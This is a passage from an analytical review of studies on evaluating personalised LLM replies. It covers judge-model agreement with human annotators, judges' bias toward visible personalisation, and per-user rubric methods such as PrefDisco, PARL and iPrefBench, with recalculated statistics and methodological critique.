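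Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.426 between annotators, 0.597 between models, and 0.300 between annotators and models. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), a blog post by the researchers, gives the example of a chatbot that recommends a computer-themed holiday because the user once mentioned being a software developer.

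People and models select different numbers of facts, which could explain most of the low agreement between them. As with the nurse and her rater, this difference limits how high kappa can go. If an annotator marks 20% of facts and a model marks 50%, kappa can be at most 0.40, and the observed 0.300 is not far below that.

The comparison with the annotators' majority vote supports this reading. The first column in the table follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

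| Model | Facts it marked relevant | Share of the annotators' relevant facts it found | Share of its choices the annotators agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 64% | 98% | 27% |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 47% | 93% | 36% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 44% | 82% | 33% |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 43% | 83% | 35% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 40% | 84% | 37% |
| **Qwen3-4B, trained on annotators' answers** | 19% | 67% | 61% |

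The untrained models found most of what the annotators considered relevant, but also a lot that the annotators did not. Training a small model on the annotators' answers made it far more selective, though the test set apparently covered only five prompts.

It is less clear that the annotators were right and the models wrong. Both had the same instructions, which were to answer yes if a fact would change the reply "in ANY way", including its tone or examples. In one case, the fact was that the user is creative, and the question was how a mode differs from a scale in music theory. The untrained Qwen3-4B answered yes, because the reply could mention how composers use modes. That seems a defensible reading of the instructions. The trained version answered no, which is probably what most people would say. Some of what Zhang, Liu and August call over-selection may therefore come from following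 the instructions literally, although they report that refining the prompt helped only marginally.

The researchers chose the three annotators from a pilot with seven people. They removed two whose proportions of yes and no answers were far from the others', then picked three whose kappas with one another were between 0.4 and 0.6. The figure of 0.426 is therefore partly a result of this selection, and a less selected panel might have disagreed more about how many facts matter. According to a caption in the appendix, the annotation screen also showed the models' votes "for reference". If the annotators saw those votes in the main study, they may have moved towards the models' answers, and the real gap would then be wider than the reported one.

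People and models can agree closely when they apply detailed guidelines to the same replies. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), two annotators and a GPT-4.1 judge used identical guidelines to score how assistants handled users' stored preferences. The judge's agreement with the annotators reached 0.87 on a version of kappa that penalises near misses only lightly. This is strong evidence that the judge could apply those guidelines, but it doesn't show that the guidelines captured what users wanted.

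People are not always better than judge models at spotting over-personalisation. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) planted errors in replies to invented users, such as following a preference the user had since changed. The next table covers 100 scenarios, 40 of which contained a reply that used information it should have ignored or gave some information too much weight.

| Who judged the replies | Over-personalised replies recognised | Acceptable replies wrongly faulted |
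|---|---|---|
| **Two annotators (average)** | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| **GLM-5** | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 32.5% | 1.0% |

GLM-5 did about as well as the annotators. Kimi K2.5 found more of the errors but also faulted a quarter of the acceptable replies, while Qwen3-32B rarely objected to anything. An evaluator who switched from one to the other could conclude that an assistant's personalisation had changed when only the judge had. (The annotators were much better than the models at recognising replies that failed to use relevant information.)

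### Personalised replies against generic ones

In the final step of the WildChat study, the five models wrote personalised replies using only the facts that most annotators had marked as relevant. This gave personalisation a better chance than it would have in practice, where a model would select the facts itself and include many more.

The annotators saw a personalised reply next to a generic one, in random order and without labels. For each relevant fact, they rated which reply they preferred given that fact. On the resulting scale, 1 is a strong preference for the generic reply, 3 is no preference and 5 is a strong preference for the personalised one.

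The annotators judged 54.6% of personalised replies to be worse than the generic ones or equal to them. The average rating was 3.18, just above the neutral rating of 3, so personalisation helped very slightly overall. Replies by GPT-5.4 and Claude averaged a little above 3, while personalisation made replies by Qwen3.5 and Gemma worse on average. The annotators rated only 80 pairs of replies, or about 16 per model if split evenly, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

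All five models also judged the replies, and each rated personalisation more favourably than the annotators did. The last column shows results corrected for noise in the annotators' ratings.

| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with annotators' average | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators** | 3.18 | – | – |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 4.02 | 0.376 | 0.49 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 3.43 | 0.362 | 0.47 |
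| **GPT-5.4** | 3.52 | 0.312 | 0.41 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 3.49 | 0.182 | 0.24 |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 3.41 | 0.111 | 0.14 |

Llama was by far the most generous judge, but it also had the highest correlation with the annotators, because correlation does not measure leniency. An evaluator who used it to decide whether personalisation was worthwhile would get a much more favourable answer than the annotators gave. Gemma's average was the closest to the annotators', but it was the worst at identifying which replies they liked.

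According to the paper's main text, the proprietary models have the best agreement, but this contradicts the paper's table, since Llama's weights are public. The top three models' scores are too close to rank in any case. If all the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's 0.376 would run from about 0.28 to 0.46. The actual interval is probably wider, because several ratings often concern the same pair of replies and so are not independent.

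### How much of the disagreement is noise?

The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325 on average, so part of the judges' poor showing must come from noise in the ratings they were trying to match. All three annotators rated each of the 367 combinations of reply pair and fact, which makes 1,101 ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula therefore applies with three raters:

reliability of the average = 3 × 0.325 / (1 + 2 × 0.325) = 0.59

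A judge that perfectly predicted the annotators' shared opinion would correlate with their average at √0.59, or 0.77. Dividing the best judge's correlation of 0.376 by this ceiling gives 0.49.

Noise in the annotators' ratings therefore explains some but not most of the gap. A corrected correlation of 0.49 means the judge's ratings share only about a quarter of their variance with the annotators' common opinion. Some of the remaining variance could be random variation in the judge's answers. The correction can't account for this variation because the researchers don't report how consistent the judges were. The correction is also approximate because the formula was not designed for rank correlations.

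A single hired annotator would rank the replies only slightly better than the judge models do, though probably with much less bias towards personalisation. By the method used earlier for the misdescribed chatbots, a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate with the average of the first three at about 0.44, compared with 0.376 for Llama and 0.362 for Claude. Zhang, Liu and August call judge models unreliable substitutes for human evaluation, which is fair if the alternative is a panel of annotators.

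The researchers trained several small models to predict the annotators' ratings, but the models' predictions reached correlations of only about 0.3 with those ratings.

More annotators would raise the ceiling, but the researchers warn in their blog post against treating the average as a single "human standard", because averaging hides the differences between people that personalisation is meant to serve.

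### Credit for mentioning the user

Judge models may overrate personalised replies because they reward visible signs of personalisation. A reply that opens with "Given your interest in machine learning…" and then repeats the generic text should score no higher than level 3 on the nurse's rubric.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 identify the replies that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, then compared each judge's average ratings for replies with and without such mentions. The annotators' averages differed by only 0.03 points. Several open-weight judges rated replies with such mentions noticeably higher. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower, close to the annotators, while Claude rated them 0.39 points lower.

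Replies that mention the user may differ from the rest in other ways, so a gap in one judge's scores does not prove that the mention caused it. But all the judges rated the same replies, so the differences between their gaps must come from the judges. Claude's penalty also departs from the annotators' opinion, so an evaluator can't fix the bias just by choosing a judge that penalises explicit mentions.

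*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested the effect of visible personalisation more directly. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts under several conditions, including ordinary settings, instructions to write as if it knew the user well, and instructions to be warm. It had no information about any user. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the replies on a ten-point scale.

| What the judge scored | Ordinary reply | Pretends to know the user | Warm reply |
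|---|---|---|---|
| **Personalisation, with no information about the user** | 1.90 | 8.89 | 3.92 |
| **Personalisation, with a randomly chosen user profile** | 4.87 | 5.48 | 5.56 |
| **Overall quality** | 8.06 | 6.46 | 7.62 |

Pretending to personalise replies raised the first score by seven points even though it lowered quality. A judge without a profile can only assess how personal a reply looks, so the score of 8.89 is perhaps reasonable, but the question put to the judge was a bad one. Giving the judge a profile removed most of the effect, though pretence and warmth still raised the score by 0.6–0.7 points. General quality had a larger effect. With the same random profiles, a much smaller model's ordinary replies scored 3.41 for personalisation and the larger model's scored 4.87, although neither model had adapted its replies. A comparison between two personalised assistants could therefore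 favour the one that writes better.

### What five models can show

Zhang, Liu and August also found that models that often mention facts about the user in their own replies tend to reward such mentions when judging. Claude mentioned such facts in only 5% of its replies and judged mentions of them most harshly. Across the five models, the rank correlation between mentioning user facts and rewarding their mention was 0.90.

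This is plausible, since a model's training could easily give it the same preferences in both roles. But with only five models, a correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings are identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Ten of the 120 possible orderings would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, so the probability of such a result by chance is about 8%, not the 4% in the paper.

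The result also depends a lot on Claude, which comes last in both rankings. Without it, the correlation across the other four models is 0.80, and a third of all possible orderings would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative. The finding is a good reason to check whether a judge shares the tendencies of the assistant it is scoring, but it is too weak to predict how a sixth model would behave.

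### The same comparison with users' own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) makes it less likely that the annotators were lukewarm about personalised replies because they were judging them on behalf of strangers. In the study, 87 people built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent experiences, then compared pairs of replies to their own earlier questions. Only one reply in each pair drew on their memories.

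How strongly the researchers urged the assistant to use the memories affected the results.

| Instructions to the assistant | Preferred the reply with memories | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use memories only if they clearly help** | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| **Use memories where relevant** | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| **Use memories whenever possible** | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

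These people chose the reply they would rather receive; they did not rate how well it was adapted to them. The researchers also selected the pairs in which the memories made the biggest difference, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. Even so, the users favoured personalised replies no more than the hired annotators had.

In the 291 pairs where users had a clear preference, GPT-5.2 predicted that they would choose the reply with memories 67.2% of the time, but they chose it 45.0% of the time. Its predictions were right in about 58% of cases, compared with 55% for always guessing the reply without memories. Accuracy was still only 59.6% when the model was given explicit criteria and warned not to favour replies for containing more personal references.

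Skywork-Reward-V2, a model trained to predict which replies people prefer, chose the reply that used the user's memories in 81.1% of pairs when it was shown those memories. When the researchers removed the memories from its input and left the replies unchanged, that fell to 19.6%. The users themselves chose that reply in 45.0% of pairs. An outside rater or judge model needs the user's profile to assess how well a reply fits the user, but seeing the profile can evidently make any use of it look like an improvement.

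The researchers got better results by training a model on the users' choices. The model learned how much weight to give 12 features of the replies and memories, and it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data with 72.8% accuracy. Extra headings and greater length were the two most influential features, ahead of any related to memory.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes 72.8% as approaching the users' own consistency. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases where their first preference had been strong. But a judge could score higher than 73.9%, because both of a user's answers contain noise and the judge has to match only one of them. If people give their usual answer 85% of the time, their two answers will match in about three quarters of cases (0.85² + 0.15²), yet a judge that always picked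 each person's usual answer would be right 85% of the time.

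## Rubrics written for a single user

The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* learned one set of weights from many users' choices, so it could not suit both a user who likes headings and one who dislikes them. A personal rubric avoids this problem by describing what one user wants. People and judge models can apply such rubrics very consistently. Checking whether the rubrics are right is harder, because it requires going back to the user.

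### Four users and the same replies

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", the habit of trying a model on one's own tasks and judging the results by feel. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and 82% had done it. As criteria for judging replies, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. A shared rubric can cover correctness well enough, but clarity and fit are harder to cover because an explanation that is clear to a beginner may be tedious to an expert.

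The researchers then had judge models take the viewpoint of four invented users and compare GPT-5.1 with a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on programming problems. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won.

| Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| **Reworded, but not for the user** | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| **Rewritten for the user** | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

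In the first row, the prompts were the same for all four users, yet GPT-5.1 nearly always lost with three of them and nearly always won with the fourth, so a shared rubric could not have produced all four results. The results differed less between users once the researchers rewrote each problem as that user might have put it, perhaps because the prompts now told the models what the user needed. The users were artificial and two of the three judges were also models being compared, so the study is better evidence of how much written criteria can matter than of how much real people differ.

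People given the same written criteria may still apply them differently. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts using the same six-part rubric, with written levels, applied different assumptions and thresholds.

A shared rubric can also build in a mistaken idea of good personalisation. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) score replies to 100 invented users on the same three criteria. One is awareness of the user's preference, because they reason that a model aware of a preference would mention it. A reply to the nurse could therefore lose points for leaving out what she already knows without saying so.

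### What 115 people's votes can show

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for differences in taste among real people. For each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, they ranked up to 20 models from that person's votes and compared the ranking with the one based on everyone's votes.

They did this with two methods. Elo ratings go up or down after every vote. The Bradley–Terry model considers all the votes together and finds the strengths that best explain them, assuming that

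probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

On average, a person's ranking of models correlated with the overall ranking at 0.43 using Elo but only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry. Using Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

But much of the disagreement could be noise. The average user entered 59 prompts, so each model appeared in only about six of that user's votes. A win rate based on six votes has a random error of about 20 percentage points. If everyone had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability of a user's win rates would be 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.36. A user's ranking would correlate with the true one at about √0.36, or 0.60. For a user with only 25 votes, the correlation would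 be 0.43. The Elo result therefore leaves some room for real differences in taste, but much less than a comparison with a perfect correlation would suggest.

The Bradley–Terry result probably arises because the method is unreliable in such small samples. For instance, it cannot give a finite strength to a model that won every one of a user's few votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences, while Elo smooths them towards the aggregate. But they calculated each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone, so other people's preferences could not have influenced the ratings. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains that Arena switched to Bradley–Terry because Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, but Arena's leaderboard pools the votes of thousands of people.

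Splitting each user's votes at random into two halves would help show whether the differences in taste are real. They would be if two halves from one person produced more similar rankings than halves from two different people. The paper contains one hint that they are real, which is that a model given a user's topics and writing style predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average ranking did. But the researchers tested the model on only 18 users, and chose its design by its results on the same 18.

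### Score levels set to a stated preference

Where users do want opposite things, the simplest remedy is to keep the criterion and change its score levels. In PrefDisco, Li and colleagues give each invented user a preferred value from 1 to 5 for features such as the complexity of terminology, and a language model writes score levels to match that value. The middle column below paraphrases their example for a user whose preferred value is 2. The right-hand column is an invented equivalent for the nurse.

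| Score | User who prefers simple language | Nurse who prefers clinical language |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Technical jargon puts the explanation out of the user's reach | Everyday words replace clinical terms, and she loses detail she needs |
| **3** | Mostly accessible, with some unnecessary technical terms | Mostly clinical, but defines some terms every nurse knows |
| **5** | Plain terms throughout, and no unnecessary jargon | Clinical terms throughout, and no needless definitions |

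"Watch for haematuria or melaena" would earn a 5 on the nurse's rubric and something close to 1 on the other.

A judge model scores each criterion separately. The total is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much the user cares about each feature:

alignment = sum of (weight × score) over all criteria

One published example shows what can go wrong. The user is a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi, and the problem is about percentages of students at a party. A correct solution in numbered steps scored 2.82 out of 5. It got the lowest score on ten of the rubric's 23 criteria, including those for gardening analogies, storytelling and cultural context. Two criteria penalised the lack of visual material, so a single good diagram could have raised the total by about 0.4. A real flower arranger might want none of this in an answer about percentages, but this user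 is only a written description, so the rubric can't be checked with her.

To check part of the process, Li and colleagues had three graduate students judge which features were relevant to 20 problems. The students agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.463), but they did not check the score levels. The paper also reports that the students matched their own majority vote 61.5% of the time, which cannot be right. When three people answer yes or no, at least two always match the majority, so the average must be at least 67%. The figure may instead be how often the model's choice of features matched the students' vote. The model had labelled half of the features relevant, so guessing would be expected to produce a 50% match, and 61.5% is not far above that.

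### Criteria from the user's own question

Another approach takes the criteria from what the user wrote when asking. The dataset LaMP-QA pairs each question with a longer account of what the person asking had in mind. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the criteria as key aspects extracted from that account. For example, one question about a difficulty at work has the criterion "Communication with Supervisor". According to *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025), a judge model scores the reply from 0 to 2 on each aspect, and these scores are averaged.

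*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 of these questions, each from a different user, to test models that predict which replies people prefer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply to meet the user's criteria and another to avoid them. The tested models saw the question and the replies but nothing about the user, and none chose the reply written to meet the criteria more than 76% of the time.

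With no information about the user, they could only guess what most people would want. That was often enough, since many of the criteria are things nearly everyone would appreciate. The two kinds of reply also differed in general quality, not only in how personal they were. Annotators rated the helpfulness of the replies written to avoid the criteria at 4.3–4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9–5.0 for the others.

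Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 72–76% of cases without the criteria, and in 98–99% when it had both the criteria and the user's earlier questions. It may have had an advantage because it wrote the replies. But the earlier questions alone tended to make other models' choices worse, so the criteria probably account for most of the improvement. On this dataset, the main difficulty is knowing the criteria.

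These criteria are more likely than PrefDisco's to describe what a real person wants, because they come from the person's own words. Extracting them can still lose information. Every aspect counts equally in the average, so a passing remark could count as much as the user's main concern.

### Criteria learned from past writing

Most people who ask an assistant something do not add an account of what they have in mind. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, learn the criteria from what a person has written before, such as product reviews, Reddit posts or news headlines. Their method, PARL, trains a language model to write rubrics as follows:

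1. The model reads a selection of one person's texts and proposes criteria, each about a single feature of style, structure or content.
2. A check against the same texts removes criteria that they do not consistently meet. At the strictest setting, a criterion stays only if every text meets it.
3. The researchers take the person's most recent text, which was not in the selection, and collect imitations of it from several personalised systems.
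4. A scoring model rates the real text and the imitations on the remaining criteria.
5. The rubric earns a reward, which is largest when the real text clearly outscores every imitation.
6. The model writes several rubrics for each person, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

For a new person, the trained model needs only the first two steps.

The main part of the reward is a product with one term for each imitation:

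term = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ × (score of real text − score of imitation)))

A term is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the real text's score rises above the imitation's. The constant κ controls how quickly the term approaches 1. Suppose κ is 10, the real text scores 0.90, and two imitations score 0.60 and 0.85. The terms are 0.95 and 0.62, and their product is 0.59. A vague rubric that gave all three texts 0.95 would get only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A version of PARL called PARL-A also multiplies the product by the real text's score, so that a rubric cannot do well by giving every text a low score.

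The next table shows the percentage of texts that met every one of a person's criteria under PARL-A.

| | Product reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The person's own text** | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| **The most successful imitations** | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| **Text from a model without personalisation** | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

The rubrics exclude most generic text but hardly distinguish the person's own writing from a good imitation. Qiu and colleagues also tried rewarding rubrics only for how well they suited the real text, without comparing it with imitations. For product reviews, at least 99.8% of every kind of text then passed. Judges could agree almost perfectly when applying such a rubric, but their scores would not measure personalisation.

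The narrow gap between real texts and imitations may be acceptable, because a reply that suits the user should pass, whoever wrote it. A rubric that rejected such a reply would be detecting authorship. A more serious problem for evaluating assistants is that PARL learns how people write, which may differ from what they like to read. The nurse might write her own notes in abbreviations but want an assistant's warnings in full sentences. Brandt and Wang's participants rated a chatbot that kept adjusting to their style as less personal than one that did not.

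### Agreement about how to apply a rubric

Given a rubric, people and judge models can apply it in much the same way. Ma and colleagues divided their 2,830 pairs among five annotators, who rated how well each reply met the user's criteria, and had Qwen2.5-32B rate the replies too. The judge and the annotators agreed on which reply was better in 97.5% of pairs. They favoured opposite replies in nine pairs, and in most of the other mismatches the judge gave both replies the same score.

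This was an easy test, because one reply in each pair was written to meet the criteria and the other to avoid them. The researchers also rewrote replies that the annotators had criticised. After this, the annotators preferred the intended reply in 2,827 of the pairs, so very few pairs were close. The judge scored the replies that avoided the criteria much higher than the annotators did, with an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12. It could distinguish very good replies from very bad ones, but it often marked needs as met when people thought they were not.

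Even on a harder test, high agreement between the judge and the annotators would not show that the criteria were right, because they all used the same criteria. If the nurse's rubric rewards brief answers but today she needs a mechanism explained so that she can teach it, the judge and the annotators could all give a brief answer a 5 even though it doesn't meet her need.

Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took more care over the criteria in *iPrefBench*. They tested phone-operating assistants on 130 tasks for one invented user, such as booking "my usual restaurant". Coding agents drafted the tasks, and experts revised them in two rounds. The rubrics separate what the assistant could infer from the user's history, such as which restaurant she meant, from what it could learn only by asking, such as the time and the number of guests.

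An average task had 2.87 personal criteria, including 0.89 that the assistant had to ask about. A rubric based only on the user's history would have missed nearly a third of the personal criteria. The best assistant, Claude Opus 5, met 76% of the criteria it could infer but only 51% of those it had to ask about.

When the history did not support a clear preference, the experts changed it until it did. This is a sensible way to make a fair test, but anyone writing a rubric for a real user would have to deal with unclear preferences.

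### When the judge has to work out the criteria

A judge that has only the user's history must infer what she wants now. Without a personal rubric, judge models predicted researchers' satisfaction with MyScholarQA's outputs no better than always guessing "liked" would have. PersEvalBench, by Liu and colleagues, helps explain how such judgements go wrong.

A language model first planned each scenario and specified whether each fact about the user should have no influence on the reply, some influence, or enough to decide it. In one scenario, a user insists on online-only options but later prefers a hybrid arrangement, so the newer preference should decide the reply and the older one should have no influence. The model then wrote the conversation and two replies, one correct and one with a single planned error. The replies had to be similar in accuracy, completeness and style. To produce a reply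 that used none of the facts about the user, the researchers showed the model only the user's request. For other errors, they gave it only selected facts.

There were nine kinds of error in three families. The examples here are invented.

| Family | Planned errors | Example with the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| **Under-personalisation** | Ignores a relevant preference, follows only part of it, or contradicts it | Explains what an INR is |
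| **Over-personalisation** | Uses irrelevant facts, applies a fact too widely, or assumes something unsupported | Recommends a holiday near a hospital |
| **Misapplied information** | Follows an outdated preference, or gives one too much or too little weight | Writes for a surgical ward after she has moved to paediatrics |

In the sample that both people and models judged, two annotators recognised an average of 94.4% of the under-personalised replies, and the best judge model recognised 63.9%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 such replies. If there were 36, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 78%, still well below the annotators' average.

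Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped the judges only slightly, so finding the evidence does not seem to have been their main problem. They often noticed an error but got its direction wrong, labelling 26.6% of the under-personalised replies as over-personalised. For example, the nurse might move to a children's ward, ask about a drug and get standard advice for adults. A judge might think that the reply relied too much on her old job, when it had ignored her job altogether.

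An evaluator who only wants to find faulty replies can tolerate this mistake, but the judge's verdicts would mislead someone trying to improve the assistant by pointing towards less personalisation where users need more.

Liu and colleagues also tested their answer key by having two annotators who had not seen it decide how much influence each fact should have. After the annotators settled their differences, their decisions matched the key in 86.3% of cases. Unlike the 97.5% in Personalized RewardBench, this figure is evidence about whether the criteria are reasonable. The annotators still disagreed with the key on about one fact in seven, so some of the judges' supposed mistakes may be defensible.

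### Asking the user to check the rubric

None of the five benchmarks and methods relied on users' approval of the criteria, and in three of them the users were invented.

| Study | Source of the criteria | Check on the criteria | Approval by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Li and colleagues** | A model, from an invented person's preferences | Students judged which features were relevant | No real user |
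| **Ma and colleagues** | The account accompanying a real question | Human validation, with a score of 4.9 out of 5 | None described |
| **Qiu and colleagues** | A model, from a real person's writing | A model compared them with that writing | None described |
| **Ning and colleagues** | Coding agents and experts | Two rounds of expert review | No real user |
| **Liu and colleagues** | A model's plan for each scenario | Annotators made the same decisions independently | No real user |

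Users can help write the rubric. Itzhak and colleagues mention EvalLM, a tool that lets people customise the rubric by hand, and users of MyScholarQA could correct their profiles and the proposed actions. Similarly, an evaluator of the nurse's assistant could have a model draft the nurse's rubric and let her edit it. She should do this before she sees any replies, because otherwise she might adjust the criteria to justify the ones she liked.

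Her approval alone would be weak evidence because she might accept criteria that fit almost any nurse, much as Forer's students accepted a generic personality sketch as accurate. A stricter test is to show her several nurses' rubrics without names and ask which one describes her best. If she can't pick out her own, its criteria are probably too general.

The rubric should also predict her ratings of replies to her own questions. In an invented example, outside raters score the same replies with four rubrics, and the evaluator correlates each set of scores with the nurses' self-ratings.

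| Rubric used by the raters | Correlation with nurses' self-ratings |
|---|---|
| **One rubric for all nurses** | 0.35 |
| **Another nurse's rubric** | 0.33 |
| **Her own, as drafted by the model** | 0.40 |
| **Her own, after she edited it** | 0.52 |

Here the model's draft is slightly better than the shared rubric, and most of the improvement comes from the nurse's corrections. If another nurse's rubric had predicted her ratings as well as her own did, the personal criteria would have added nothing, even if the raters had agreed on every score.
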